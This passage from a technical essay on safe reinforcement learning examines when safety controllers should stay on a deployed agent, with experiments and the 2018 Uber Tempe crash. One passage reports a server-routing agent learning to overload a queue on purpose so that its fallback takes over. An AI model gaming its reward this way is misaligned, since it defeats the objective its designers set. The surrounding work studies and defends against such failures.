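At the blind doorway, the training-only controller prevents every collision during training, but the policy it leaves behind causes collisions. Whether that is a success depends on the meaning of "safe exploration". Aray, who worked on OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of test environments for safe learning, discussed the term on the forum LessWrong with the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah. Shah said that in machine learning it currently means that the agent avoids accidental mistakes. His example was training a self-driving car without a single collision, which engineers can achieve by using their own knowledge to guide the training.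 The doorway controller succeeds by that standard, though Shah didn't think the definition made sense for much more powerful AI systems.

Hubinger objected that "accident" is hard to define. If it means any failure that the training objective would penalise, it also covers every mistake the finished agent makes in new conditions, and safe exploration becomes the whole problem of generalisation. He preferred to define safe exploration as improving across-episode exploration, which a training algorithm adds to help the agent learn, even though it can lower reward in the current episode. Aray agreed with much of this but expected the boundaries between episodes to disappear eventually, since people learn without them. Aray also doubted that accidents form a sharp category, because a robot arm should avoid needless wear as well as crashes into the table.

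Another participant suggested judging a learning algorithm by its total regret, meaning the reward it loses through worse choices across all episodes. This is the most useful standard for deciding whether to remove a controller, because those episodes can include deployment. An agent that tried the fast route 20 times without a controller would hit about four people and then switch to the slow route. An agent that trained with the controller would hit nobody in training, but would hit about 200,000 people over a million trips on the fast route if deployed without the controller. Nobody should train the first agent among real people, but it could learn the same lesson harmlessly in a simulator.

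Wagener and colleagues, like Alshiekh and colleagues, require safety in both training and deployment. Each requirement needs separate evidence, because the controller may be the only reason an agent avoids collisions while the controller is running.

### Keep it, remove it or keep a smaller one

The main argument for keeping the controller is that its guarantee covers the actions it lets through, not the ones the policy proposes. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) concludes that when a filter enforces safety this way, the unfiltered policy doesn't inherit the guarantee and the filter has to stay on at deployment. Policies can also adapt to a particular filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because its robot policies learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. According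 to a theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), keeping the filter needn't make the agent worse at its task.

It has to be the *same* filter, though. Suppose engineers replace the ceiling-camera controller with one on the robot that stops in time for only 90% of the people who step out. The fast route is then worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 100) = 7.62,

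which is less than the slow route's 8. A policy that trained with the better controller would still take the fast route and would hit somebody on 2% of trips. The replacement would have to stop in time for about 92% of them before the fast route was worth taking, even by this scoring.

Engineers who want to remove the controller usually cite its cost, delays, sensor errors and conflicts with the policy. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* describes such a conflict. An unsafe policy can trigger frequent or large corrections, and because the filter prioritizes safety over the task, the machine can drift far from the policy's intended behavior. Carr and colleagues give two further reasons for removal. A shield may be too conservative, for instance when it blocks outcomes that are unfortunate but not dangerous. A policy without a shield is also easier to verify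 formally, because the analysis doesn't have to include the shield. But they warn that an agent will be too reliant on its shield if the shield is removed suddenly, and they measured many more violations after sudden removal than after gradual removal.

These are good reasons to want a policy that doesn't need the controller, but they aren't evidence that a particular policy can do without it. Training may also partly resolve conflict between the policy and the controller. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* alternates training steps that improve task performance with blocks of steps that improve safety, to try to make the policy itself safer. If this works, a permanent controller will have less to correct.

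One compromise is to remove the parts that are available only in training, such as the human supervisor, the slow planner and the hidden information, and keep a simple rule that runs on the machine's own sensors. For the corridor robot, this would be the braking rule, which is fast, needs little computation and rarely interferes if the policy is good. The rule can't prevent a collision when somebody steps out inside the robot's stopping distance, so the policy still has to learn to avoid the doorway. Engineers should finish the training in a simulator with only the braking rule active, so that the policy learns which dangers the rule won't prevent.

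For machines that can seriously injure people, the smaller controller is usually the best choice. Removing the controller completely makes more sense where failures do little damage, or where the controller causes more harm than it prevents.

### The emergency brake that Uber switched off

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was a modified Volvo with a factory system that warned of collisions and braked if the driver didn't respond. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, this system was active when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's experimental software drove. The software therefore ran without this fallback, even though it was less proven than a human driver.

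Uber and Volvo gave the investigators two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize their commands if both systems tried to brake. The NTSB had earlier explained in its preliminary report that emergency braking was off "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior" (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Engineers cite such sensor errors and conflicts when they argue for removing a controller.

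Uber's software had its own emergency rule, which the company had weakened because it worried about false alarms. If preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, the software held back the brakes for one second. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over, but the software didn't alert them. Afterwards it braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

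The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, with the car travelling at about 70 km/h. Based on the recorded speeds, she was then about 22 metres ahead, and the car covered about 19 metres during the one-second delay. It hit her at 63 km/h. If the brakes had acted instantly at 7 metres per second squared, the impact speed would have been about 28 km/h. The police found that the car could slow at about 9 metres per second squared, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres.

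That left the operator as the only fallback. She had looked down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. She took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked whether operators were paying attention.

Volvo later simulated how its factory system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In 17 of them, the system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 16 km/h. These results may be optimistic because Volvo was testing its own product, the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 69 km/h, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. Even so, the system would probably have made the crash less severe.

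The crash is useful for judging the arguments for removal, but it isn't evidence of dependence, because Uber's software hadn't learned to drive with the factory brake on. The radar interference and the missing priority rule were real problems, but both came from how the two systems were connected. Engineers could in principle have moved one set of radars to another frequency and given priority to the harder braking command. In draft testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB (2019) concluded that switching off Volvo's systems without replacing their full capabilities had removed a layer of safety and made the tests riskier.

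Uber's test cars had driven the route where the crash happened about 50,000 times before it, but that record did not show that the factory brake was unnecessary. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allow, even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision.

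## Training an agent that will keep its controller

If the controller stays in the finished agent, training should prepare the policy for the machine and the controller together. The policy can rely on the controller to prevent failures, but it still has to learn which proposed actions lead to good results after the controller corrects them. Whether it learns this depends on what the training program records when the controller changes an action.

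### Proposed and executed actions

A learning algorithm learns from records of single steps, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When the controller changes the action, the program can record the action the policy proposed, the action the machine executed, or both.

The car from earlier sections is travelling at 10 metres per second and is 11.2 metres from a wall. The policy proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, a smallest-correction filter reduces this to 1, and the car earns a reward of 1 for the metre it covers in the next 0.1 seconds. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record such a step. In this example, any penalty a method includes is 0.1 times the square of the correction.

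| What the program records | Action | Reward | What the agent learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The proposal | 2 | 1 | Proposing 2 here earns 1 |
| The proposal, with a penalty | 2 | 0.9 | Proposing 2 here earns 0.9 |
| The executed action | 1 | 1 | Accelerating at 1 here earns 1 |
| Both | 2 and 1 | 0.9 and 1 | Proposing 1 is slightly better than proposing 2 |

On-policy methods learn only from actions drawn from the current policy. They make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. If the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each record moves μ by an amount proportional to

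A × (a − μ)/σ²,

where a is the recorded action and A is how much better than expected the result was.

Suppose μ is 2 and σ is 0.5. The policy proposes 1.5 once and 2.5 once, the filter reduces both to 1, and both results are slightly worse than expected (A = −0.1). If the program records the proposals, the updates are +0.2 and −0.2. These correctly cancel out because the difference between the proposals had no effect. If the program records the executed action, both updates are +0.4, and the policy shifts towards harder acceleration without any evidence that it is better. *Safety Filtering While Training* therefore requires on-policy methods to store the proposal.

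Off-policy methods can estimate an action's value regardless of what chose it, so they can store the executed action and learn from the filter's choices as they would from an expert's. But an agent that will keep its controller still needs to learn what its own proposals lead to. Suppose braking is worth 6 in some state, accelerating at 1 is worth 5, and the network wrongly estimates 8 for accelerating at 2. The policy proposes 2, and the filter reduces it to 1. If the program records only the executed action, nothing corrects the estimate of 8, so the policy may keep proposing 2 and getting 5. If the program records the proposal instead, the estimate falls towards 5 and the policy switches to braking.

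Masking avoids the choice, because the agent can propose only permitted actions. But the program must also apply the mask when it estimates future value. Otherwise it may base a state's value on an action that the mask forbids there.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four kinds of record on a simulated drone that had to hold its position, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Storing the proposal with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and outperformed the average for agents trained without a controller. Storing the executed action, or both actions, helped only when the controller made the smallest correction, and worsened performance when the controller substituted a random safe action. The averages combine on-policy and off-policy algorithms, so they are stronger evidence for using the penalty than for matching the record to the algorithm.

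In the pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues, training on executed actions failed for both an on-policy and an off-policy algorithm. It also failed when random safe actions replaced the fallback's actions. But each test run stopped the first time the policy proposed an unrecoverable action, so the experiment did not measure how well these policies balance the pendulum while the controller corrects them.

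### Many proposals, one result

At 11.2 metres from the wall, the filter reduces proposals of 1.5, 2 and 5 to the same acceleration, so all three earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). Aliasing removes information that the policy needs in order to improve.

Suppose braking early would be better here. A policy whose proposals average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, proposes less than 1 about 2% of the time, so it occasionally tries something gentler and can learn from the result. But nothing in the reward stops the average from drifting up to 5. The policy will then practically never propose less than 1, because 1 is eight standard deviations below the average.

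How much harm this does depends on where engineers put the filter. They can treat it as part of the environment and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. A second network, the critic, then estimates the value of each proposal, and the policy moves in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises. Alternatively, they can make the filter the last layer of the policy network and calculate how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. By the chain rule,

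effect of the proposal on value = effect of the executed action on value × effect of the proposal on the executed action.

The last factor is zero for every acceleration that the filter reduces to 1, so the policy gets no signal, even if the critic has correctly learned that accelerating at 1 is a poor choice. When an action has several parts, the filter removes only some of the signal. For the robot in front of a long wall, it removes the signal about motion into the wall but keeps the signal about sideways motion.

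Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same in both designs. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. But with suitable remedies, that design matched or outperformed the other in a range of environments. It takes more computation, because training requires differentiating through the filter's optimisation problem.

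The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the correction. If the penalty is 0.1 times the squared correction, proposals of 1.5, 2 and 5 incur penalties of 0.025, 0.1 and 1.6, so moving towards 1 again increases the reward. A fixed penalty per intervention is the same for all three proposals, so it gives the policy no information about which way to move. Markgraf and colleagues report that, in earlier work, agents trained with proportional penalties often outperformed those trained with fixed penalties or none. When the filter is part of the policy, engineers can instead add a term for the distance between the proposed and executed actions to the training objective.

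The penalty also changes the task. If the best behaviour is to drive close to the filter's limit, an agent that explores by randomly varying its actions will sometimes cross the limit and be penalised. A heavy penalty teaches it to keep further away than safety requires.

### When a filter costs nothing

Engineers often expect a permanent filter to limit how good the agent can become. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that this isn't inevitable. The theorem concerns a "perfect" filter, which meets two conditions in every state of the safe set:

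- whatever the policy proposes, the filter's output is safe
- if the proposal is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Here an action counts as safe only if every state that could follow it is in the safe set. The theorem also assumes that every training run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the rewards and the filter don't change over time.

Under these assumptions, the agent never leaves the safe set during training, however bad its proposals are. An algorithm that converges in an ordinary environment also converges in the filtered one. If the trained policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the same policy, run with the same filter, has a return within ε of the best safe policy's in the real environment.

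The proof compares two equations for the best achievable value V of a state. Write φ(s, a) for the filter's output when the policy proposes a in state s. In the filtered environment,

V(s) = max over all proposals a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows the filter's output. For an agent that chooses only safe actions,

V(s) = max over safe actions a of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)].

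Across all possible proposals a, the filter outputs exactly the safe actions, because the first condition excludes unsafe actions and the second ensures that no safe action is missing. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same options. Because γ is less than 1, each equation has only one bounded solution, so the two solutions are equal.

Suppose braking is worth 3 in some state, holding speed is worth 5, and accelerating would be worth 8 if it weren't unsafe. A perfect filter might change "accelerate" to "hold speed" or to "brake". Either way, the agent's best proposal is worth 5, the same as the best safe action. The theorem therefore doesn't require the filter to make the smallest correction, and replacing unsafe actions with hard braking would do just as well in the long run.

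If the filter is too cautious and also turns "hold speed" into "brake", every proposal is worth 3. The agent can still train safely and converge, but only to the best policy the filter allows, and more training can't recover the missing 2. The braking formula is too cautious in this way because it ignores swerves. An agent trained with it can match the best policy that always leaves room to stop, but on an open road that policy may be slower than the best safe one.

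The assumption that the filter doesn't change also matters in practice. A stall timer may violate it by responding differently to the same position and speed depending on how long the robot has been still. Engineers can restore the assumption by adding the timer's reading to the state that the policy receives. The violation is harder to fix when the controller keeps learning alongside the agent.

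The theorem was tested by training a small simulated car on two tasks, driving to a goal between pillars and driving fast around a circle inside four walls. A fallback was learned for each task and used to build two filters. One relied on a learned estimate of danger. The other simulated the fallback for up to 100 steps after each proposal and accepted the proposal only if the car stopped safely. Over five runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The learned-estimate filter allowed some, but fewer than either comparison method without a filter.

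Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the return of the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter also learned faster and achieved a clearly higher return. The theorem doesn't predict that gain, because it describes only the end result of training. The paper suggests that the filter kept the agent from wasting training time on crashes into the walls, which are common when the reward favours speed.

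The figure of zero violations covers only the period when the agent was learning its task. The fallback was trained separately for two million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the task. This training can still be worthwhile because engineers can reuse the filter for other tasks on the same machine, as long as the machine's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

### Filtering, penalties and safe starts on a drone

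*Safety Filtering While Training* tested three changes to training, separately and together: filtering the agent's actions, penalising the agent by the squared size of each correction, and starting each training run in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan. A state can be within all the limits and still have no safe plan, as when a car is 8 metres from a wall but needs 10 to stop. The program therefore draws random starting states until the filter finds a safe plan from one. This also satisfies the theorem's assumption about where training runs start.

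In simulation, a small drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight. The researchers set the position limits 5% inside the edges of the figure, so the drone couldn't follow the path exactly without breaking them. All the agents in the table flew their tests with the filter on, and the highest possible return was 250.

| Training method | Return in tests | Training steps that broke a limit | Jerkiness of commands |
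| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 83% | 16.4 |
| No filter, best penalty for breaking limits | 210 | 67% | 4.7 |
| All three changes, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 0.23% | 9.4 |
| All three changes, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 0.22% | 7.5 |
| All three changes, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 0.22% | 3.8 |
| All three changes, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 0.22% | 3.0 |

The gain in return is modest. Training with an ordinary penalty for breaking limits and no filter gave a return of 210, and the returns varied by about 14, so a lead of 4 is weak evidence. The difference in violations is far larger. The few that remained happened because the researchers let the filter exceed its limits slightly, with a penalty, when it couldn't find a plan that satisfied them all. None of the agents broke a limit in tests with the filter on.

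Jerky commands are a sign that the policy keeps choosing actions that the filter has to correct. A heavier penalty made the flight smoother, but a weight of 100 eliminated most of the increase in the agent's return.

Filtering made each training step about five times slower, but filtered agents with safe starts needed only about a tenth as many steps to reach 80% of their final return and 40% as many to pass a return of 200. They would therefore need about half as much computing time to reach the first mark and about twice as much to reach the second. The number of steps matters more on a real machine, where practice is slow and crashes are expensive.

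The researchers also trained policies in a more detailed simulator and flew each one five times on a real drone. Out of a possible 375, the agent trained with all three changes scored 316, the one trained with only a penalty for breaking limits scored 312, and the one trained with neither filter nor penalty scored 264. Both experiments suggest that a policy needs some training signal about the limits to work well with a filter, and that a simple penalty provides much of that signal. Training with the filter on also makes the training itself much safer.

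### Robots that play against each other

An opponent can exploit a policy that doesn't fit its filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* trained four-legged robots for a game in which each robot tries to be first to reach the other's end of a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

A filter first learned to keep its robot safe against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. The game-playing policies then trained with that filter on and kept it after training. They received no penalty when the filter corrected their actions and no information about the filter, so they learned about it only from what happened after they proposed an action.

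The paper extends the theorem about perfect filters to two players. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If both players train to an equilibrium with perfect filters, their filtered behaviour is also an equilibrium of the original game when both are limited to safe actions. The result doesn't cover an opponent willing to take unsafe actions, who might gain by doing so.

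In a simulated tournament, the robots trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games and avoided safety violations in 90%. Robots trained without it, using four other methods, won between 37% and 56%. Adding the filter to these robots only during the tournament improved their safety by up to 22 percentage points, and made those from one method slightly safer than the robots trained with the filter. But their win rates changed by at most 7 points, because their policies kept producing actions that the filter had to correct.

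In a second version of the game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter late lowered the win rate of the best of the four methods from 68% to 46% and did not improve safety. This is the strongest evidence in these studies for training with the filter that the agent will keep, because the filter was the same in every case and only the training differed.

The robots trained with the filter still broke a safety rule in 10% of games, so the learned filter was imperfect and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. The tests on a real robot against a human opponent are less informative. The robot trained with the filter succeeded in 7 out of 10 attempts in each role, while the next best managed 5 as attacker and 6 as defender. The samples are small, and because the other robots had no filter at all, the tests can't separate the benefit of training with a filter from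 the benefit of having one during the tests.

### Training wheels for overloaded servers

A policy can also keep learning after deployment, with the controller limiting the harm from its mistakes. Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues call such a controller "training wheels" in *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*. Their agent distributes requests among ten simulated servers. It can also send a duplicate of a slow request to another server, which saves time when the servers are quiet but can overload them when they are busy.

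The fallback takes over when any server's queue reaches 100 requests. It sends each new request to the shortest queue, makes no duplicates and stays in control until every queue is empty. This works as long as requests arrive more slowly than the servers together can handle them. If they arrive faster, no way of distributing them will shorten the queues.

The agent's penalty at any moment is the number of unfinished requests, and every second under the fallback adds as much penalty as 500 more unfinished requests. Mao and colleagues found the fallback penalty necessary because a new policy chooses almost at random and does worse than the fallback. Without the penalty, the agent learns to overload a queue quickly so that the fallback takes over. A permanent controller can therefore leave an agent stuck at the fallback's level of performance, even though better policies exist.

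Mao and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty doesn't change which policy is best, provided that the best policy never triggers the fallback. If the best policy sometimes lets a queue grow to 120 during a short burst, a limit of 100 rules that policy out. An overcautious filter causes the same problem, and here the remedy is a higher limit.

The researchers changed the workload three times without warning. Each time, the old policy soon overloaded a queue and the fallback took over. The longest queue stayed below 300 requests and the response time below 100 milliseconds while the agent adapted. Without the fallback, queues grew without limit early in training. On two of the workloads, the adapted policies reduced response times by 9.8% and 11.5% compared with the best fixed rule for each.

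The agent learns with an on-policy method, so the program has to discard the data collected while the fallback is in control. The fallback stays in control longest just after a workload change, when the agent most needs to learn.

### Retraining after each override

The Neural Simplex Architecture, by Phan and colleagues, keeps training the policy while the fallback is in control. The policy still proposes actions, and a simulator predicts what each one would do over a single step. The program stores the proposal with a large penalty if it is unrecoverable and with its ordinary reward otherwise, then updates the network. An off-policy method can use these records even though the machine never carried out the actions. The program doesn't train on the fallback's own actions, because the policy might learn to imitate the fallback and perform worse.

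Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover driving to a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback controller brakes, turns to a random safe heading and drives on. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, about twice the distance at which a rover at full speed triggers a takeover. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 trips, which produced about 71,000 updates.

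The researchers then tested the policy by itself from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it made an unrecoverable proposal on 100 trips and reached the target on 865. After retraining, it made an unrecoverable proposal on 8 trips and reached the target on 970. Three million further steps of the original training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because retraining concentrated on situations that the policy handled badly. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places, so part of the improvement may be specific to that course.

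Their other example was a simulated insulin pump. The pump cannot take back insulin it has delivered, so the strongest available fallback is to switch the pump off, which must happen before an overdose. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained the policy, which left plenty of room for improvement.

This kind of retraining depends on an accurate one-step model, because the program has to evaluate actions the machine never takes. It also means the policy in service is no longer the one engineers tested, which is acceptable only because the controller also checks every action the new policy proposes.

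## Training an agent that will lose its controller

If engineers plan to remove the controller after training, the policy has to learn which of its proposed actions would have caused failures, even though the controller prevents those failures. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents and then tested them with and without a controller. The results show that ordinary training can fall far short of teaching the policy this.

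### Dependence in spacecraft docking

Most of these agents learned to dock a simulated spacecraft. The craft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from a second craft and must come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The controller enforces a speed limit that falls as the craft gets closer, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. For each combination of settings, Hamilton and colleagues trained ten agents with different random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices in training). They tested each agent 100 times with the controller on and 100 times with it off.

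The table covers a two-dimensional version of the task. The agents learned with PPO, an on-policy algorithm. The controller simulated its fallback from the predicted next state and took over if the fallback couldn't keep the craft safe from there.

| Training | Docked, controller on | Docked, controller off | Steps over the speed limit per attempt, controller off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
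| Controller, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| No controller, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No controller, penalty for speeding | 91% | 93% | 1 |

Hamilton and colleagues treat a large drop in performance without the controller, such as the one from 92% to 34%, as the sign of dependence. But this drop doesn't prove that training with the controller did any harm. Agents trained without a controller dropped almost as far when one added only for the test was taken away, from 73% to 27%, which is slightly worse than the agents that had trained with it. Neither group was penalized for speeding during training. Agents that were penalized, and trained without a controller, docked by themselves in 93% of attempts.

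A success rate can also hide an agent's dependence on its controller, because the agent can exceed the speed limit most of the way and still dock. With another type of controller and no penalty, agents succeeded about as often with the controller on (85%) as with it off (83%), but the unassisted agents were over the speed limit on 155 of the 230 steps in an average attempt.

The type of controller mattered too. These are the results for PPO agents that paid a penalty for interventions:

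| Controller | 2D, on | 2D, off | 3D, on | 3D, off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switches to fallback; safe region defined in advance | 88% | 89% | 94% | 93% |
| Switches to fallback; fallback simulated at each step | 73% | 46% | 89% | 92% |
| Smallest correction; safe region defined in advance | 93% | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| Smallest correction; fallback simulated at each step | 95% | 77% | 3% | 0% |

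Hamilton and colleagues recommend a switching rule that uses a region defined in advance, arguing that it intervenes only at the last moment and so leaves the agent more room to explore. A smallest-correction filter also corrects harmless behaviour. In the 2D task, agents trained only with the speeding penalty broke the limit on about one step per attempt, but a filter added for the test corrected them on 135 steps. Penalising each correction would therefore mostly punish acceptable flying.

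The size of the penalty may explain the rest of the pattern. Agents lost 0.001 for each step on which the controller intervened, while docking earned 1. In the 2D task with the simulated fallback, agents trained with the penalty still triggered the controller on 108 steps per attempt, for a total penalty of about 0.11. In 3D, the same type of controller seems to have let the craft exceed the maximum speed, because agents trained without a penalty scored about −33 with the controller on, far lower than interventions and a failed docking can explain. The rewards listed for penalised agents also include a penalty of at least 0.1 for every step over the maximum speed, at least a hundred times the penalty for an intervention. The 3D agents therefore probably had a much stronger reason to slow down by themselves. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

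In the same experiments, dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC, an off-policy algorithm. This comparison is weak evidence, because the SAC agents hardly ever docked, with or without a controller, and the task's designers had chosen its rewards with PPO in mind. On a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, agents trained with either algorithm nearly always managed without the controller, except for PPO agents trained on the executed action instead of the proposed one. Those agents lasted the full 200 steps with the controller and an average of 65 without it.

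Hamilton and colleagues say the random seed determines which agents become dependent, citing the large spread in success rates. The 34% success rate has a standard deviation of 0.47, but any yes-or-no result that averages 0.34 has that standard deviation, whether ten agents each dock a third of the time or three always dock and the others hardly ever do. Only separate results for each agent could show whether dependence varies between them.

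### Charging for each rescue

A penalty for interventions works only if it is large enough to change what the agent prefers. Take the corridor robot's two routes to the ward. With the controller on, the fast route past the blind doorway is worth 9.8 and needs a rescue on one trip in five, while the slow route is worth 8. If each rescue costs the agent p, the fast route is worth

9.8 − 0.2p,

which falls below 8 only when p exceeds 9. With a penalty of 5, the fast route is still worth 8.8, so the agent pays for its rescues and goes on needing them.

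A penalty just above 9 is enough for this doorway but too small for a quieter one. If somebody steps out on only one trip in twenty, the fast route is worth 9.95 with the controller, and the penalty has to exceed 39 to make the robot choose the slow route. The robot should still take the slow route once the controller is gone, because the fast one would then be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

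The penalty that works at any doorway equals the harm that the rescue prevents. A rescued trip earns 9 and a collision earns −100, so the penalty should be 109. The fast route through the busy doorway is then worth 9.8 − 21.8 = −12, the same as without the controller. Engineers rarely know this number, since they would have to put a value on a collision that has never happened, but the calculation shows why a small penalty has so little effect.

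When the penalty for each intervention is high, false alarms sharply reduce the agent's expected reward. Suppose the controller also brakes for a shadow on one slow trip in ten. With a penalty of 109 per intervention, the expected reward for the slow route falls to 8 − 10.9 = −2.9, and the robot does better by never leaving its charging station than by delivering anything. Engineers therefore need a controller that rarely intervenes without cause before they raise the penalty.

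Wagener and colleagues varied the penalty on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. With larger penalties, the agent learned safe behaviour earlier in training, and the finished policy was safer when run without its controller but earned a lower return.

Wagener and colleagues use an example like the following to show that, for any fixed penalty, there is an environment in which the best-scoring policy still triggers the controller. Suppose a robot earns 1 for entering a passage and gets stuck 100 steps later in a position where the controller rejects every action it can propose. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away is discounted to 37% of its size, so it must exceed 2.7 to keep the robot out. If the passage is 500 steps long, the penalty must exceed 150. Very large penalties also make estimates of the return so variable that learning suffers. Their solution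 is a controller that always leaves the agent at least one acceptable action.

### Ending the run at an intervention

Wagener and colleagues call their method SAILR. Its intervention rule compares the proposed action with the fallback. Let risk(s, a) be the estimated chance of failure if the machine takes action a in state s and follows the fallback from then on. The rule intervenes when

risk(s, a) − risk(s, fallback) > η,

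where η is a threshold that the engineers choose. The left-hand side is called the advantage, here measured in risk instead of reward.

For example, on a dry floor, driving on might carry a 5% risk and braking 0.1%. The advantage is 4.9%, so with η at 1% the controller brakes. On ice, driving on might carry a 31% risk and braking 30%. A safety critic that blocks every action above 10% would hand control to the fallback there, although braking is barely safer. The advantage is 1%, which does not exceed η, so SAILR lets the agent continue and perhaps find something better than either. The least risky action in any state is never riskier than the fallback, so the rule always allows at least one action.

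When an intervention occurs during training, the fallback takes the real machine to safety, while the learning algorithm receives a record in which the rejected proposal led to a penalty and ended the run, with no reward afterwards. In effect, the policy learns in a substitute environment that matches the real one until the first rejected proposal, where the run ends. Engineers can train the policy with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

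If the run ends when the controller stops the robot, a smaller penalty is enough because the agent also loses the rest of its reward. In the corridor example, the fast route is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2p, where p is the penalty. This equals the slow route's 8 when p is zero, so any positive penalty makes the slow route better.

### The guarantee without the controller

Wagener and colleagues prove a limit on how often the finished policy fails when it runs alone. With a penalty of 1 for each run that ends in an intervention,

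policy's risk ≤ fallback's risk + (η + σ)/(1 − γ) + ε.

The fallback's risk is its estimated chance of failure from the start of the task. The error σ measures how overoptimistic the risk estimates can be from one step to the next, γ is the discount factor, and the learning error ε is how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible in the substitute environment. All the risks are discounted, so later failures count for less.

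Suppose the discount is 0.99, the fallback fails 1% of the time, the learning error is 0.02, and η and σ are both zero. The policy's risk is then at most 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. Raising η, the tolerance at each step, to 0.001 increases this limit by 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1, to 0.13, because the tolerance can accumulate over a run.

The proof compares runs with and without the controller. If the controller would never have intervened in a run, the run goes the same way without it, so failures in such runs are no more common than failures with the controller in place. If the controller would have intervened, training penalized the policy for the same proposal. A policy that scores close to the best possible can't make such proposals often, because it had an acceptable alternative in every state.

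This last step requires very accurate training. Returns can reach 100 at this discount, so an error of 0.02 is only 0.02% of the maximum return. An error of 1 would be excellent in most applications, but here it makes the limit useless, since no probability exceeds 1. A heavier penalty helps because the last term is divided by the penalty. With a penalty of 50, an error of 1 again adds only 0.02. But the heavier penalty also makes the policy more cautious, raising the possible loss of return from 101 to 150 times the chance that the best safe policy would trigger the controller.

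The theorem also assumes that the policy can observe the full state. At the quiet version of the blind doorway, where somebody steps out on one trip in twenty, ending the run with a penalty of p makes the fast route worth 9.5 − 0.05p. A penalty of 1 leaves it well above 8. Braking is an acceptable alternative at the moment of danger, but only the controller, with its ceiling cameras, can detect when it is needed.

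### Tests on a point robot and a runner

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR in two simulations. In one, a robot earned reward for driving fast around a circle but had to stay inside a strip half as wide as the circle. The fallback slowed it to a stop. In the other, a half-cheetah had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. They compared SAILR with three methods that balance reward against a separate safety cost, one of which also filters actions with a learned critic.

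SAILR caused far fewer violations in training than the other methods, by orders of magnitude on the half-cheetah. On the driving task, its trained policies also earned more reward than the others and were safer without the controller. On the half-cheetah, its trained policies performed about as well as those of the best-known alternative.

The half-cheetah experiments show that a policy can train without violations and still be unsafe once its controller is removed. One controller used a simple rule that predicted the runner's height one step ahead and intervened if the height would leave the permitted range. It allowed no violations during training, but the policies trained under it were consistently unsafe without it. Policies trained under a second controller, which planned 16 steps ahead, were consistently safe. Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule probably left the runner in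 positions where no action was acceptable.

The planning controller needed a lot of computation, and each run took 24 hours on a 64-core server. It also needed a model of the runner, and the researchers tried inaccurate ones. On the driving task, when the model had half the robot's true mass and the risk estimate counted only actual failures, violations mounted and learning was unstable. Making the estimate rise as the robot approached the edge largely fixed both problems.

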